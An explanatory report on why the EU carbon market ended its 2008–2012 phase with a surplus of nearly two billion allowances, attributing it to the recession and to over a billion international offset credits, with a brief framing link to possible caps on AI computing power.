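# Recession and international offset credits as causes of the EU carbon market's surplus, 2008–2012, and the lessons for caps on AI computing power

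## How the EU carbon market worked in 2008–2012 and how its surplus is counted

The European Union Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases. Governments cap the total emissions of the power plants and factories in the system, issue permits up to that cap and let firms trade them, an arrangement known as "cap and trade". The system started in 2005. Its second trading period, Phase II, ran from the start of 2008 to the end of 2012, the same five years in which industrialised countries had to meet their emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol. When it ended, firms held almost two billion unused permits, about as many as all the installations in the system needed for a year. Emissions had fallen in the recession, and firms had handed in over a billion credits from projects abroad in place of permits.

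A cap is slack when the people it covers would stay below it anyway. A compute cap, meaning a limit on the computation or the AI chips that a developer or a state may use, could become slack if demand for computation dropped or if better algorithms did more with the same computation. Anyone can use the EU's public registry of allowances and emissions to measure how slack its carbon cap became. Even so, officials and analysts published surplus totals ranging from 955 million to more than two billion allowances, all within two years of one another. Most of the spread comes from differences in the date and scope of each count.

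### Allowances, national caps and the yearly surrender

An allowance permits its holder to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2), or an amount of another greenhouse gas with the same warming effect. By the end of Phase II the system covered over 12,000 factories and power stations in 29 countries (the EU's 27 members plus Liechtenstein and Norway), according to Mondo Visione's *EU Emissions Trading System* (2013), a reprint of a European Commission press release of 16 May 2013. Gloaguen and Alberola (2013) put the system's share of the EU's CO2 emissions in 2012 at 45 per cent in *One billion tonnes of CO2 avoided by the EU power sector*, a brief from the French research group CDC Climat. Airlines joined in 2012 with their own allowances, which most counts of the surplus leave out.

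In Phase II (2008–2012), the EU's cap was the sum of 27 national totals, about two billion allowances a year. Each member state drew up a National Allocation Plan that set how many allowances it would issue and which installations would get them, and the Commission ruled on the plans. In 2013, a single cap that falls by 1.74 per cent a year replaced the national plans. The European Commission's *The state of the European carbon market in 2012* (2012) lists this first among the changes for Phase III (2013–2020).

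Supply, by contrast, rose during Phase II. Governments gradually released allowances they had reserved for new installations and auctioned more each year, so the number issued rose from 1,994 million in 2008 to 2,084 million in 2011. By the middle of 2012, some of the reserves had still not reached the market, and some governments had not decided whether to release theirs. A count of the surplus includes a reserved allowance only once a government hands it out or sells it.

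Firms received about 96 per cent of their allowances for free, or 7,888 million of the 8,171 million issued by the end of 2011, according to the European Commission's *Information provided on the functioning of the EU Emissions Trading System* (2012). This staff paper is the main source for the yearly figures. The law let governments auction up to a tenth of the total, and they auctioned or sold 283 million, mostly in Germany and the United Kingdom. Governments had fixed the quantities before the recession, and a factory that cut production generally kept its allocation. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2014) for a later reform attributed the imbalance partly to the mismatch between this fixed supply and a demand that changes with the business cycle and fuel prices.

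Each February, an installation received its free allowances for the current year. After the year ended, it reported its emissions, and an independent verifier checked the report. By 30 April, it had to surrender one allowance or eligible credit for each tonne it had emitted in the previous year. Nearly all installations complied. According to Mondo Visione's text, fewer than 1 per cent were short of units for their 2012 emissions at the deadline, and these accounted for less than 1 per cent of the emissions covered. The number of units surrendered was therefore nearly equal to the number of tonnes of verified emissions.

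Because firms received each year's allowances in February, before the April deadline, they could use them to cover the previous year's emissions. Firms as a whole needed to do this only for 2008, when emissions exceeded the supply of allowances and credits by 24 million tonnes and they made up the difference with allowances received in February 2009.

Firms with too few allowances bought from firms with too many. Gloaguen and Alberola found that, over the whole phase, power stations were 648 million allowances short and co-generation plants, which produce heat and electricity together, were 168 million short, while steelworks had 356 million to spare and cement works 281 million. The system's surplus is the net total of all firms' shortfalls and surpluses, so it can be large while many firms still have to buy.

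Firms could bank unused allowances, that is, keep them for surrender in a later year, even across the change from Phase II to Phase III. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) explains that the leftover Phase II allowances were deleted at the changeover and replaced with an equal number of Phase III allowances. An allowance that a steelworks did not need in 2009 could therefore let a power station emit a tonne in 2015, which is why the surplus is counted by adding up the yearly differences over the whole period.

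### Why a surrendered credit adds one allowance to the surplus

Installations could also surrender international credits, each representing one tonne of emissions cut or avoided by a project outside the cap. The two main kinds recognised in Phase II were both created under the Kyoto Protocol. Certified Emission Reductions (CERs) came from projects in developing countries under the Clean Development Mechanism, and Emission Reduction Units (ERUs) came from Joint Implementation projects in countries that had Kyoto targets. The credit limit, the most that installations could surrender over the five years, was about 1.4 billion. They used roughly three-quarters of it, slowly at first and then much faster as the supply of credits grew and new restrictions approached.

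A plant that receives 100 free allowances and emits 100 tonnes can surrender all its allowances, which leaves no surplus. If it instead buys ten offset credits and surrenders them with 90 allowances, it still meets its obligation in full, with the same emissions. It keeps ten allowances that it can sell or bank, and these add to the market's surplus.

The general case takes one line of algebra. Let A be the allowances issued, C the credits surrendered and E the verified emissions. Since every tonne needs one unit, the allowances surrendered come to E − C. The surplus is the allowances issued minus the allowances surrendered:

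Surplus = A − (E − C) = A + C − E

If nothing else changes, the surplus grows by one for each extra credit used and for each tonne by which emissions fall. The European Commission notes in a footnote to its 2012 report that a credit used for compliance "frees up one allowance". A tonne avoided by closing a furnace in Spain therefore adds as much to the surplus as a credit from a project in China, although the two differ in their effect on the atmosphere. Once credits are allowed, the cap alone no longer fixes emissions inside the EU. Over time, installations may emit one tonne for every allowance and every credit, and the scheme relies on the projects abroad to have cut the tonnes that the credits cover.

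This sum includes only credits that installations surrendered, not those that firms bought and kept in their accounts. By the first quarter of 2012, the United Nations bodies that run the Clean Development Mechanism had issued 877 million CERs, but only the 450 million that installations in the EU ETS had surrendered count toward the sum.

### The count from 2008 to 2011

The European Commission's staff paper gives each term of the identity for the 27 member states, excluding airlines. The last row of the table adds up the yearly changes.

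| Million | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowances issued (A) | 1,994 | 2,024 | 2,070 | 2,084 | 8,171 |
| Credits surrendered (C) | 82 | 81 | 134 | 252 | 549 |
| Verified emissions (E) | 2,100 | 1,860 | 1,919 | 1,886 | 7,765 |
| Change in surplus (A + C − E) | −24 | 244 | 285 | 450 | 955 |
| Surplus at the end of the year | −24 | 220 | 505 | 955 | |

The figures are rounded, so some sums are off by one. For example, the printed numbers for 2009 give 245, but the Commission reports 244.

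In 2008, the last year of scarcity in Phase II, the supply of 2,076 million units (1,994 million allowances and 82 million credits) fell short of emissions of 2,100 million tonnes. In 2009 emissions fell by 11.4 per cent as the recession reduced industrial output and electricity demand, while governments issued 30 million more allowances than the year before. The market went from a small deficit to a surplus of 220 million. The surplus grew faster in 2010, even though emissions recovered by 59 million tonnes, because governments issued 46 million more allowances and firms surrendered 53 million more credits. It grew most in 2011, by 450 million units, or about a quarter of a year's emissions, as emissions fell by 33 million tonnes and credit use nearly doubled.

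The Commission's November 2012 report gives the same yearly numbers as the staff paper but labels the row "cumulative surplus". The entries for 2008 to 2011 are yearly changes, and only the final figure of 955 million is cumulative. A reader who relies on the label would think the surplus was 450 million at the end of 2011, less than half the actual amount.

The staff paper also gives two variants of the total. Without the credits, the surplus would have been 406 million (8,171 − 7,765), assuming that firms would have emitted just as much with no credits to use. That assumption matters when dividing the surplus between its causes. Including Norway lowers the total to 940 million, because Norwegian installations emitted about 78 million tonnes over the four years and had only about 62 million allowances and credits to cover them.

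The Commission deliberately left firms' free allowances for 2012 out of the surplus, although firms had them by February of that year and could have used them for 2011 emissions. Its staff counted them as 2012 supply because firms would need many of them for 2012 emissions. Counting everything in firms' accounts that spring would have raised the surplus by up to two billion allowances, but most of the increase would not have been true surplus.

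### The whole of Phase II

Over all five years, again excluding airlines, Gloaguen and Alberola count 9,996 million free allowances, 400 million auctioned allowances and 8,662 million surrendered allowances. These figures give a surplus of 1,734 million, but the paper reports 1,742 million. The eight million difference probably comes from the auction figure, which looks rounded.

The identity provides a check on this result because it uses emissions and credits instead of surrendered allowances. The brief's yearly emissions for 2008 to 2012 add up to 9,708 million tonnes, and its credit total is 1,048 million. The surplus is then 10,396 + 1,048 − 9,708 = 1,736 million, within two million of the first result. The press release that Mondo Visione reprinted has consistent figures, with installations surrendering 9,708 million units for Phase II, made up of 1,047 million credits and 8,661 million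 allowances.

These totals also allow an estimate for 2012, which the staff paper was published too early to cover. The brief includes Norway, so the figures to subtract are the Commission's totals with Norway, which match the brief's emissions for 2008 to 2011 to within a million tonnes a year. On that basis, governments issued about 2,170 million allowances in 2012 and firms surrendered about 490 million credits, against emissions of 1,866 million tonnes. The surplus therefore grew by nearly 800 million that year, almost as much as in the previous four years combined. Emissions fell by only 2 per cent in 2012, which explains little of the increase. Most of it came from credits, whose use almost doubled again. The rest came from allowances, which exceeded emissions by some 300 million.

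The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2019* (2020) gives a more exact, official figure. It puts the "banking total" of Phase II, meaning all allowances issued in the phase and not surrendered or cancelled, at 1,749,540,826. This is 7.5 million, or less than 0.5 per cent, above Gloaguen and Alberola's total. The Commission must publish such a count every year under the law that set up the Market Stability Reserve, which since 2019 has withheld allowances from auction when the surplus is large. The legal definition uses the identity above, counted from 1 January 2008, and also subtracts allowances that their holders have given up for cancellation and allowances in the reserve. The Phase II figure no longer changes, and it is still the first line of the calculation that the Commission published in June 2026.

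In that publication, the European Commission notes that the banked total of 1.75 billion allowances already reflects the roughly 1.1 billion credits from Phase II, because each credit left one allowance unused. Adding the credits to the total would count them twice. The 497 million credits listed separately belong to Phase III, when firms could no longer surrender credits directly and had to exchange them for allowances first.

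### Phase III allowances sold before Phase III began

The counts so far include only Phase II allowances. By the end of 2012, firms and traders also held allowances valid only from 2013, because public bodies had started to sell the next phase's supply early. They did this in two ways.

The first was NER300, a programme to fund demonstration projects in carbon capture and storage and in innovative renewable energy. The EU had set aside 300 million allowances for it from the Phase III reserve for new installations. The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, sold 200 million of them on the market in 2011 and 2012, according to the European Commission's 2020 publication, and the other 100 million in 2013 and 2014.

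The second was a round of early auctions, for which the Commission planned 120 million allowances in 2012. Power companies had asked for these auctions. They sell much of their electricity up to three years ahead and like to secure the allowances for it at the time of the sale, which is called hedging. While they got their allowances free, they had to buy almost none to hedge. Most of them would get no free allowances from 2013, so they had to buy allowances from 2011 onwards, as they began to sell power for delivery in 2013.

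Commission staff illustrated the effect with an invented generator that emits 100 tonnes a year and receives 99 free allowances a year until 2012 and none afterwards. It sells a quarter of its electricity two years ahead and another quarter one year ahead, and buys the matching allowances when it makes each sale. From 2008 to 2010 it has to buy one allowance a year. In 2011 it has to buy 26, because it is already selling power for 2013, and in 2012 it has to buy 51. In 2013 it has to buy 100, but from then on auctions supply 99 a year.

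The European Commission's staff could not give a firm figure for power companies' demand for allowances to cover sales they had already made, but thought it would probably reach hundreds of millions of allowances by the end of 2012. Companies will not readily sell allowances held for this purpose, but those allowances still count as surplus. The timing of the early auctions was unlucky. When the Commission decided on them in 2011, its economists expected the EU economy to grow by 1.9 per cent in 2012, but by February 2012 they expected no growth.

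Neither kind of early sale enlarged the caps. The Commission cut the auctions planned for 2013 and 2014 by 60 million allowances each to make up for the early auctions, and the NER300 allowances came from a reserve inside the Phase III cap. Because the sales only brought supply forward, they count towards the spare allowances in the market on 1 January 2013 but not towards the amount by which Phase II's supply exceeded its needs.

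### Reconciling the published totals

| Published total | As of | Publisher and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 955 million | End of 2011 | European Commission, mid-2012 | Phase II allowances, EU-27, without airlines |
| 1.4 billion | End of 2012, projected | European Commission, mid-2012 | The same, plus a repeat of 2011's increase |
| 1.5 to 2 billion | Start of Phase III, projected | European Commission, November 2012 | As above, with more credits, leftover reserves and early sales |
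| Almost 2 billion | End of 2012 | Mondo Visione, May 2013 | Phase II allowances and Phase III allowances sold early |
| 1,742 million | End of Phase II | Gloaguen and Alberola, October 2013 | Phase II allowances, without airlines |
| 1,750 million | Start of Phase III | European Commission, 2020 | Phase II allowances neither surrendered nor cancelled |

The first row's figure differs from the others because of its date. Commission staff projected the 1.4 billion by adding another 450 million to the 955 million, to show the effect of another year like 2011. They warned that the true figure would probably be higher, and it was, by about 350 million. In November 2012 the Commission raised its forecast to well over 1.5 billion and possibly 2 billion, and it expected the early sales and the leftover reserves together to add some 500 million by the end of 2013. A larger figure also circulates,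 a surplus of 2,325 million at the end of 2012, but that was an assumption in 2010 modelling in which firms used credits to the potential maximum.

The 1.75 billion and two billion figures differ mostly because they count different allowances. Including the 200 million NER300 allowances raises the banked total from 1.75 billion to 1.95 billion, and also including the 120 million planned for early auctions raises it to 2.07 billion.

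That last sum does not quite match the Commission's own figures. Its May 2013 press release gives the surplus as "almost two billion" and lists the early auctions among its components, without quantities. Its January 2014 impact assessment gives both "around 2 billion" at the start of Phase III and "more than 2 billion" since the beginning of Phase II. Its *Annex to the Report on the functioning of the European carbon market* (2015) states that the surplus reached two billion in 2012. The auctions may have sold less than planned, and the May 2013 count may have started from a lower Phase II total than the later official one. Either way, the "two billion" figure is accurate only to within about a hundred million.

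One estimate of the Phase II surplus does not match the others. I4CE's *The EU ETS as bellwether of a flawed European Internal Energy Market* (2013), a June 2013 notice on the website that also hosts Gloaguen and Alberola's brief, gives 1,425 million, credits included, which is more than 300 million below the other totals. The notice has a wider scope, since its figures for 2012 emissions (1,950 million tonnes) and for credits (1,059 million) match the other sources only if airlines are added. But airlines surrendered just 83 million units for 2012, far too few to explain the gap. Leaving the 400 million auctioned allowances out of the supply would produce a gap of about the right size, but this explanation is a guess. The October brief, the official banked total and the two calculations using the identity all agree to within 16 million, so the June figure is best set aside.

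## How the recession cut demand for allowances

In 2006, two years before Phase II began, analysts worried mainly that governments would hand out too many allowances. Governments had done so in the trial period of 2005 to 2007, and the leftover allowances became worthless because firms could not carry them into 2008. The growth rates that forecasters tried did not include a recession deep enough to create a surplus by itself.

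### What forecasters expected

Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues (2006), in *Emission projections 2008-2012 versus NAPs II*, compared the draft national plans with projected emissions. They simulated every power station in Europe and took growth rates for other industries from two sets of projections. Combining these with four fuel-price forecasts and three rates of economic growth gave 24 scenarios. Even with no carbon price and no international credits, emissions stayed below the draft caps in 15 to 20 per cent of the scenarios. Adding 100 million credits a year raised that share to half. They estimated that the plans needed to shrink by about 200 million allowances a year to give the market an even chance of holding a price near €20, assuming that firms also used about 200 million credits a year.

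Kettner, Kletzan-Slamanig and Köppl (2011) report in *The EU Emission Trading Scheme* that the Commission made a cut of about that size, reducing the proposed national totals by 10.4 per cent on average. Only Denmark, France, Slovenia and the United Kingdom kept the totals they had asked for, and the Baltic states lost about half of theirs.

The cap looked tight. Cutting the 2,178 million allowances a year in the draft plans by 10.4 per cent gives a rough figure of 1,950 million. The sensitivity table in Neuhoff and colleagues lists 14 projections of yearly emissions, from 2,143 million tonnes with a carbon price of €20 to 2,444 million with no carbon price and expensive fuel. Without credits, firms would have been short of allowances in all 14. An allowance cost more than €20 in the first half of 2008, which suggests that traders also expected a shortage, and emissions that year did exceed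 supply.

The weak point in Neuhoff and colleagues' analysis was its narrow range of growth rates. In the slowest case, the economy grew 0.75 percentage points a year less than in the central case, which lowered emissions by 3 per cent, or about 70 million tonnes a year. In 2009 alone, covered emissions fell by 240 million tonnes.

Forecasters were slow to see how large the effect would be. Early in the recession, analysts at the bank Barclays Capital predicted a surplus of 23 million allowances over the five years, according to Energy Risk's *EU ETS to be long Phase II*, a short item in a trade magazine. That would cover about four days of emissions. The analysts correctly blamed the sharp contraction of Europe's economy, but the final surplus was about 75 times as large as they predicted. Even without the international credits, it was nearly 700 million allowances.

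Pearson and Worthington (2009), in *ETS S.O.S*, came much closer with 1.6 billion. Writing in July 2009 for Sandbag, a British campaign group, they added up nearly 400 million spare allowances in industry, over 300 million left in the reserves for new plants and over 900 million credits. Their accuracy was partly luck, because they extrapolated from 2008 data, before the worst year of the slump, and left out the power stations' shortage. In a footnote they put the system as a whole 265 million short before counting the reserves. Including the power stations brings their forecast down to roughly 950 million.

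By 2010, the European Commission knew the 2009 emissions and could forecast the surplus more accurately. It predicted a surplus of 550 to 900 million allowances for the phase, excluding offset credits. The actual surplus, also excluding credits, was about 690 million.

### From lost output to spare allowances

Suppose a steelworks receives 100 free allowances and normally emits 100 tonnes. Its customers cancel orders, so it runs its furnaces less and emits 70 tonnes. The government fixed its allocation before the phase began, so it still has 100 allowances and can sell or bank the spare 30. It has invested nothing in cleaner production, so its emissions will rise again when orders return.

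Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels move with GDP, both between countries and over time (Bowen, Martin and colleagues, 2015). In 2009 the EU's GDP shrank by 4.3 per cent and emissions in the sectors outside the scheme fell by around 4 per cent. Emissions inside the scheme fell by 11.4 per cent, nearly three times as much. Early reports put this fall at 11.2 or 11.6 per cent, depending on how complete the data were and which countries they covered.

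The scheme covers the parts of the economy whose output rises and falls most with the business cycle. Steel, cement, glass and bricks go into buildings, cars and machines, which households and firms can put off buying when incomes fall or banks stop lending. People still drive to work and heat their homes in a recession, but the scheme did not cover those activities. In 2012 the European Commission listed extending the scheme to sectors less dependent on the business cycle as a possible reform.

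Kettner and colleagues matched allowances to emissions for each sector. The table groups the smaller sectors together, and the percentages are calculated from the rounded figures.

| Sector (millions) | Free allowances 2008 | Free allowances 2009 | Emissions 2008 | Emissions 2009 | Emissions 2010 | Change in emissions, 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and heat | 950 | 942 | 1,215 | 1,100 | 1,098 | −9% |
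| Iron and steel | 200 | 200 | 157 | 111 | 135 | −29% |
| Cement and lime | 194 | 195 | 176 | 142 | 143 | −19% |
| Refineries | 144 | 145 | 142 | 134 | 131 | −6% |
| All others | 296 | 303 | 254 | 226 | 239 | −11% |
| Total | 1,785 | 1,785 | 1,944 | 1,713 | 1,745 | −12% |

The totals are lower than the Commission's because the data leave out Bulgaria, Cyprus, auctioned allowances and those that governments gave to new plants. Free allocation did not change between 2008 and 2009, while emissions fell by 231 million tonnes. Power and heat accounted for half of that fall because the sector is so large, although its percentage drop was modest. Steel and cement, with 17 per cent of emissions in 2008, accounted for another 35 per cent. As a result, free allowances went from about 8 per cent below emissions in 2008 to about 4 per cent above them in 2009.

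Emissions fell much more in some countries than in others in 2009. According to a Commission press release of May 2010, reprinted by Mondo Visione (2010), they fell by 24 per cent in Romania and Estonia, 16 per cent in Spain and Italy, 9 per cent in Germany and 3 per cent in the Netherlands. German installations emitted 472 million tonnes in 2008 and 428 million in 2009. According to Umweltbundesamt (2010), the German environment agency, about 431 million allowances a year were available from free allocation and auctions. Germany had been about 40 million allowances short in 2008, but in the agency's view it then became more a seller than a buyer.

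The recession was one of several causes of the 2009 fall in emissions. In its press release, the Commission also mentioned the carbon price and low gas prices, which made it attractive to generate power from gas instead of coal. Weak demand for energy was one reason gas prices were low, so their effect is hard to separate from the recession's.

### Why power stations emitted less

Electricity use in the EU fell by 5 to 6 per cent in 2009, but the power sector's emissions fell by 9 per cent, according to *EU capped carbon emissions fall* (2010), a news item from IEMA, a British professional body for environmental managers. In it, the Barclays analyst Trevor Sikorski pointed to a shift towards gas and renewables as well as the depth of the recession.

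The order in which power stations run also matters. Wind turbines, hydroelectric dams and nuclear reactors cost little to run once built, so they keep running when demand is weak. Grid operators and power companies turn down coal and gas plants, which cost more to run because of their fuel. If coal and gas plants supply half of a country's electricity and demand falls by 5 per cent, their output can fall by 10 per cent, even with no new wind farms and no change in fuel prices.

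Declercq, Delarue and D'haeseleer (2011), in *Impact of the economic recession on the European power sector's CO2 emissions*, used a simulation model to estimate the recession's effect. They first ran the model with the actual electricity demand, carbon price and fuel prices of 2008 and 2009, then with estimates of what each would have been without the recession. The difference in emissions between the runs measures how much the recession changed emissions through demand, the carbon price or fuel prices.

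Lower demand for electricity had by far the largest effect, cutting emissions by about 175 million tonnes over the two years. Lower fuel prices, mainly cheap gas in 2009, cut another 17 million, though this figure is only indicative. The lower carbon price added about 30 million tonnes because it made coal plants cheaper to run compared with gas plants. Together, the three changes cut emissions by about 150 million tonnes. This is less than the 162 million obtained by adding the separate effects, probably because the effects interact. For example, a lower carbon price can shift less generation from gas to coal when fewer plants are running.

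The 30 million extra tonnes that power stations emitted because allowances had become cheap used up 30 million allowances, so the surplus grew a little more slowly than the drop in demand alone would imply. These emissions cancelled about a sixth of the demand effect.

A reduction of 150 million tonnes equals about two-thirds of the market's 220 million surplus at the end of 2009. The estimate depends on the model and on assumptions about what electricity use would have been without a recession. But Chèze, Chevallier and colleagues, using a different method, analysed emissions from 1,453 power plants between 2005 and 2012 and found that the recession was the leading cause of the fall in emissions during Phase II.

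### A partial recovery and a second slowdown

The EU's economy grew by 2 per cent in 2010, but emissions covered by the carbon market rose by only a quarter of the amount they had fallen the year before. The European Environment Agency noted that emissions were still far below their pre-recession level.

Emissions recovered unevenly across industries and countries. Iron and steel regained 24 of the 46 million tonnes it had lost, as the table shows. Cement regained one of its 34 million, and power and heat regained nothing. According to Gloaguen and Alberola, German emissions climbed back to 455 million tonnes, which left the country short of allowances again, while Spain's fell from 137 to 122 million. They attribute Spain's move into surplus largely to the slump in cement and the growth of renewable energy.

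Analysts then expected a steady recovery. Electricity Forum's *EU emissions down 2.6 percent as recession continues* quotes Marcus Ferdinand of the research firm Point Carbon, who said output and other indicators looked promising in the first half of 2011. In the second half, fears over Greek and southern European debt grew and industrial production slowed. The EU's GDP still grew by 1.5 per cent that year, but emissions covered by the market fell by 1.8 per cent by the Commission's final count. In 2012, with the economy stagnant, they fell by another 2 per cent.

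The surplus kept growing through these years because emissions stayed below the number of allowances and credits coming in each year. Emissions did rise in 2010, but they were still 180 million tonnes below their 2008 level. Firms could bank all the allowances left unused each year.

Compounding the yearly growth rates puts GDP in 2011 about 1 per cent below its 2008 level, while covered emissions were 10 per cent below theirs. Part of the gap arose because heavy industry recovered more slowly than the economy as a whole, and part because Europe changed how it made its electricity. Gloaguen and Alberola report that gas-fired power stations cut their emissions from 273 to 175 million tonnes between 2008 and 2012, while coal-fired stations emitted more from 2009 on. They attribute this to cheap coal from the United States, a low carbon price and renewable energy, which took sales from gas plants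 but not from the cheaper coal plants. How much of the fall in emissions was due to the recession and how much to renewables is disputed.

### Supply that rose as demand fell

The European Commission observed in 2012 that the supply of allowances was rising while demand for them fell. Governments issued 90 million more in 2011 than in 2008. Of the increase, 47 million were free allowances, partly from reserves for new plants, and governments auctioned or sold the other 43 million.

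When an installation closed, governments were also supposed to add its allowances to these reserves. Few plants opened during the recession and more closed, whereas in a boom new plants would have claimed the reserves and emitted the matching tonnes. Pearson and Worthington thought that the reserves were probably filling faster than governments could hand out the allowances, and cited a Deutsche Bank estimate that at least 311 million would be left by 2012.

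Neuhoff and colleagues found that national plans ruled out selling unused reserves in six countries, namely Cyprus, Denmark, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and Portugal. France and Ireland committed to cancelling theirs, and most other governments meant to give them away or auction them. By mid-2012 some governments had already sold unused reserves, and European Commission staff expected these reserves to supply over 100 million more allowances before the phase ended. In its press release on 2012, reprinted by Mondo Visione, the Commission listed the remaining reserves among the sources of the surplus. The recession could therefore add to the surplus by stopping a power station from being built, as well as by leaving existing furnaces half idle.

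When demand was high, firms could buy credits from abroad, which kept the price in check, but the rules gave governments no way to reduce supply in a slump. Pearson and Worthington criticised this imbalance and proposed that governments set a minimum price at their remaining auctions. Neuhoff and colleagues had suggested a minimum price three years earlier. If every government auctioned the full 10 per cent of allowances that the law allowed, about 200 million a year, and refused to sell below a set price, fewer allowances would reach the market whenever emissions were low. They thought this would cover the range of uncertainty in their projections. Governments auctioned only about 4 per cent over the phase.

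One advantage of a fixed supply is that the cap becomes easier to meet in a recession, when firms have the least money to spend on meeting it. Connie Hedegaard, the EU's Climate Commissioner, said in the May 2010 press release that it was good that the crisis had made it easier to reduce emissions. But she added that the crisis had weakened the price signal and that European firms had invested far less in innovation than planned.

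### Who held the spare allowances

At the end of Phase II, steelworks and cement works had a combined surplus of 637 million allowances, almost enough to cover the shortage of 648 million in power generation. Gloaguen and Alberola, who report these totals, note that some data for 2012 were missing.

Governments had planned for power stations to be short of allowances. Kettner and colleagues cite earlier research finding that most countries set a tighter limit for the energy sector because it faced less foreign competition and had more scope to cut emissions. Power was already the only sector with a shortage in 2005 to 2007. Pearson and Worthington estimated that the 2008 allocations required power companies to cut emissions by 245 million tonnes but let industrial emissions rise by nearly 55 million tonnes. They argued that industry would have had spare allowances even without a recession.

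The sector figures give an estimate of how much of each industry's surplus would have built up without the slump. Steel had 43 million spare allowances in 2008, and five years at that rate would have produced 215 million, about 60 per cent of its final surplus of 356 million. Cement had 18 million spare allowances in 2008, which would have come to 90 million over five years, about a third of its final 281 million. Generous allocation therefore explains most of the steel surplus, and the recession explains most of the cement surplus. This split is rough because steel output was already falling in late 2008 and the two studies may define the sectors differently.

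The recession increased the surplus that free allocation had given industry and reduced the power sector's shortage. Between 2008 and 2009, the steel industry's surplus rose from 21 to 45 per cent of its free allowances, and the ceramics industry's rose from 25 to 48 per cent. The power sector's shortage fell from 28 to 17 per cent of its free allowances. Industry therefore had more allowances to sell, while power companies needed to buy fewer.

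Pearson and Worthington expected industry to accumulate 387 million spare allowances over the phase, worth €5.4 billion at the mid-2009 price of €14, and objected that the scheme was paying polluters for doing nothing. Steel and cement alone ended the phase with 250 million more than Pearson and Worthington had forecast for all of industry, although by then each allowance sold for much less.

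## How over a billion international credits entered the market

Steelworks and cement works ended Phase II with hundreds of millions of spare allowances, yet many of them had still bought international credits. The number of credits a firm used had little to do with whether it was short of allowances. Credits cost less than allowances, so using them was profitable even for firms with allowances to spare.

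### From a project to a surrendered credit

Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a paper mill in India can earn credits by changing its evaporators to use less steam. The mill's owner writes a design document that describes the project and estimates a baseline, meaning the emissions that would have occurred without it. If the United Nations board accepts the document, it registers the project. The owner then measures the mill's emissions, a verifier checks them, and the board issues one credit, called a CER, for each tonne below the baseline. With a baseline of 100,000 tonnes and measured emissions of 60,000, the mill would earn 40,000 credits. Nobody can measure what would have happened without the project, so whether a credit represents a real cut depends on the accuracy of the baseline.

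The mill is real, but the tonnages above are invented. Stephan, Bellassen and Alberola (2014), in *Use of Kyoto Credits by European Industrial Installations*, traced its credits through the public registries. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO had contracted to buy them. By May 2013 the project had earned 175,000 CERs, and a Finnish paper manufacturer had surrendered 20,000 of them to cover its own emissions.

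A project could take three years from start-up to its first credits. Once issued, credits took seven months on average to reach the account of the firm that would surrender them. Some large companies financed projects themselves or paid into carbon funds, but most bought credits on an exchange or through a broker, and few cared where a credit came from. The French cement maker Lafarge had three foreign cement projects that earned CERs, and other companies' plants in Europe surrendered about 510,000 of these. Lafarge's 17 installations surrendered 5.8 million credits, none from its own projects.

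Joint Implementation projects followed a similar path, but the accounting differed. Their host countries had Kyoto targets, so they held national stocks of Kyoto allowances and gave up one allowance for each ERU (Jones, 2013, *A Report on the European Union Emissions Trading System (EU-ETS)*). Unlike CERs, ERUs therefore did not add to the total number of units under the Kyoto Protocol. Russia and Ukraine had far more Kyoto allowances than they needed, so they lost little by giving some up.

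The cheapest credits came from destroying industrial gases. HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, warms the climate about 12,000 times as much as the same mass of CO2. Stephan and colleagues cite an estimate by the chemical company DuPont that destroying it in developing countries costs €0.15 per tonne of CO2 equivalent. A factory that burned one tonne would spend about €1,800 and earn about 12,000 credits, worth €96,000 at €8 each, roughly their lowest price during the 2009 downturn. Investors went to these factories first, and turned to renewable energy and energy efficiency once they had covered most of the factories.

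### How governments set the credit limit

Each government set a credit limit in its National Allocation Plan, as a percentage of an installation's free allocation, and the Commission approved it. The limits ranged from zero in Estonia, which later allowed 10 per cent for 2011 and 2012, to 20 per cent in Germany, Spain, Norway and Latvia. They averaged 13.6 per cent, or about 1.4 billion credits over the phase.

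Except in Hungary, Latvia and Lithuania, an installation could use its five-year entitlement to credits at any time. If the limit was 20 per cent of its allocation, five years' entitlement equalled one year's allocation. According to Sandbag (2016), ThyssenKrupp's steel plant in Duisburg covered 56 per cent of its 2008 emissions with credits.

Governments set the limits on international credits before the recession, when they feared that allowances would become too expensive. Elsworth, Worthington and Morris (2012), in *Help or Hindrance?*, a Sandbag report, attribute the most generous limits to fear of a runaway carbon price and to the size of some countries' industrial base. Thomas Bernheim, a Commission official, said in a presentation to the European Parliament that credits were meant to contain the cost of compliance but had instead become a major driver of the surplus (Bernheim (2012),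 in *What role for offsetting in post-2012 climate policy?*).

The limit on credits was a flawed safeguard against high prices because it did not depend on the price or on emissions. A steelworks that lost a third of its orders in 2009 kept its full credit entitlement.

Firms could use international credits in addition to the allowances issued under the cap. The Commission had cut the draft national plans by roughly 227 million allowances a year. The credit limit, spread evenly, let firms bring in 280 million credits a year, more than the whole cut. They surrendered 209 million a year on average, which replaced about nine-tenths of the allowances removed.

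The law that the EU adopted in 2009 for Phase III let installations carry forward to 2020 any entitlements they had not used by the end of 2012. It also raised the lowest national limits to 11 per cent and gave small entitlements to newly covered plants. Altogether the law added about 250 million credits over eight years, or 31 million a year, a ninth of the Phase II rate. Published totals for 2008 to 2020 range from about 1.6 to 1.7 billion credits.

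In *Cap or Trap*, Morris (2010) warned that unused credits would carry slack from Phase II into Phase III and delay emission cuts within the EU. Much of the slack did carry over, though largely as banked allowances. A firm that surrendered a credit in 2012 used up part of its credit entitlement but freed an allowance to bank. Either would let it emit one more tonne before 2020, so as long as the rules stayed the same, it had little reason to use its credits early.

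### Why a firm with spare allowances bought credits

Suppose a cement plant receives a million free allowances for 2012 and emits 700,000 tonnes. It has 300,000 allowances to spare and needs no international credits, but its national limit still lets it use 200,000 of them.

In mid-November 2012, according to Elsworth and colleagues, an allowance cost €7.20 and a CER €0.72. The firm buys 200,000 CERs for €144,000 and surrenders them with 500,000 allowances to cover its 700,000 tonnes of emissions. It now has 500,000 spare allowances instead of 300,000. The extra 200,000 are worth €1.44 million, so the firm has made €1,296,000 without changing anything at its kilns.

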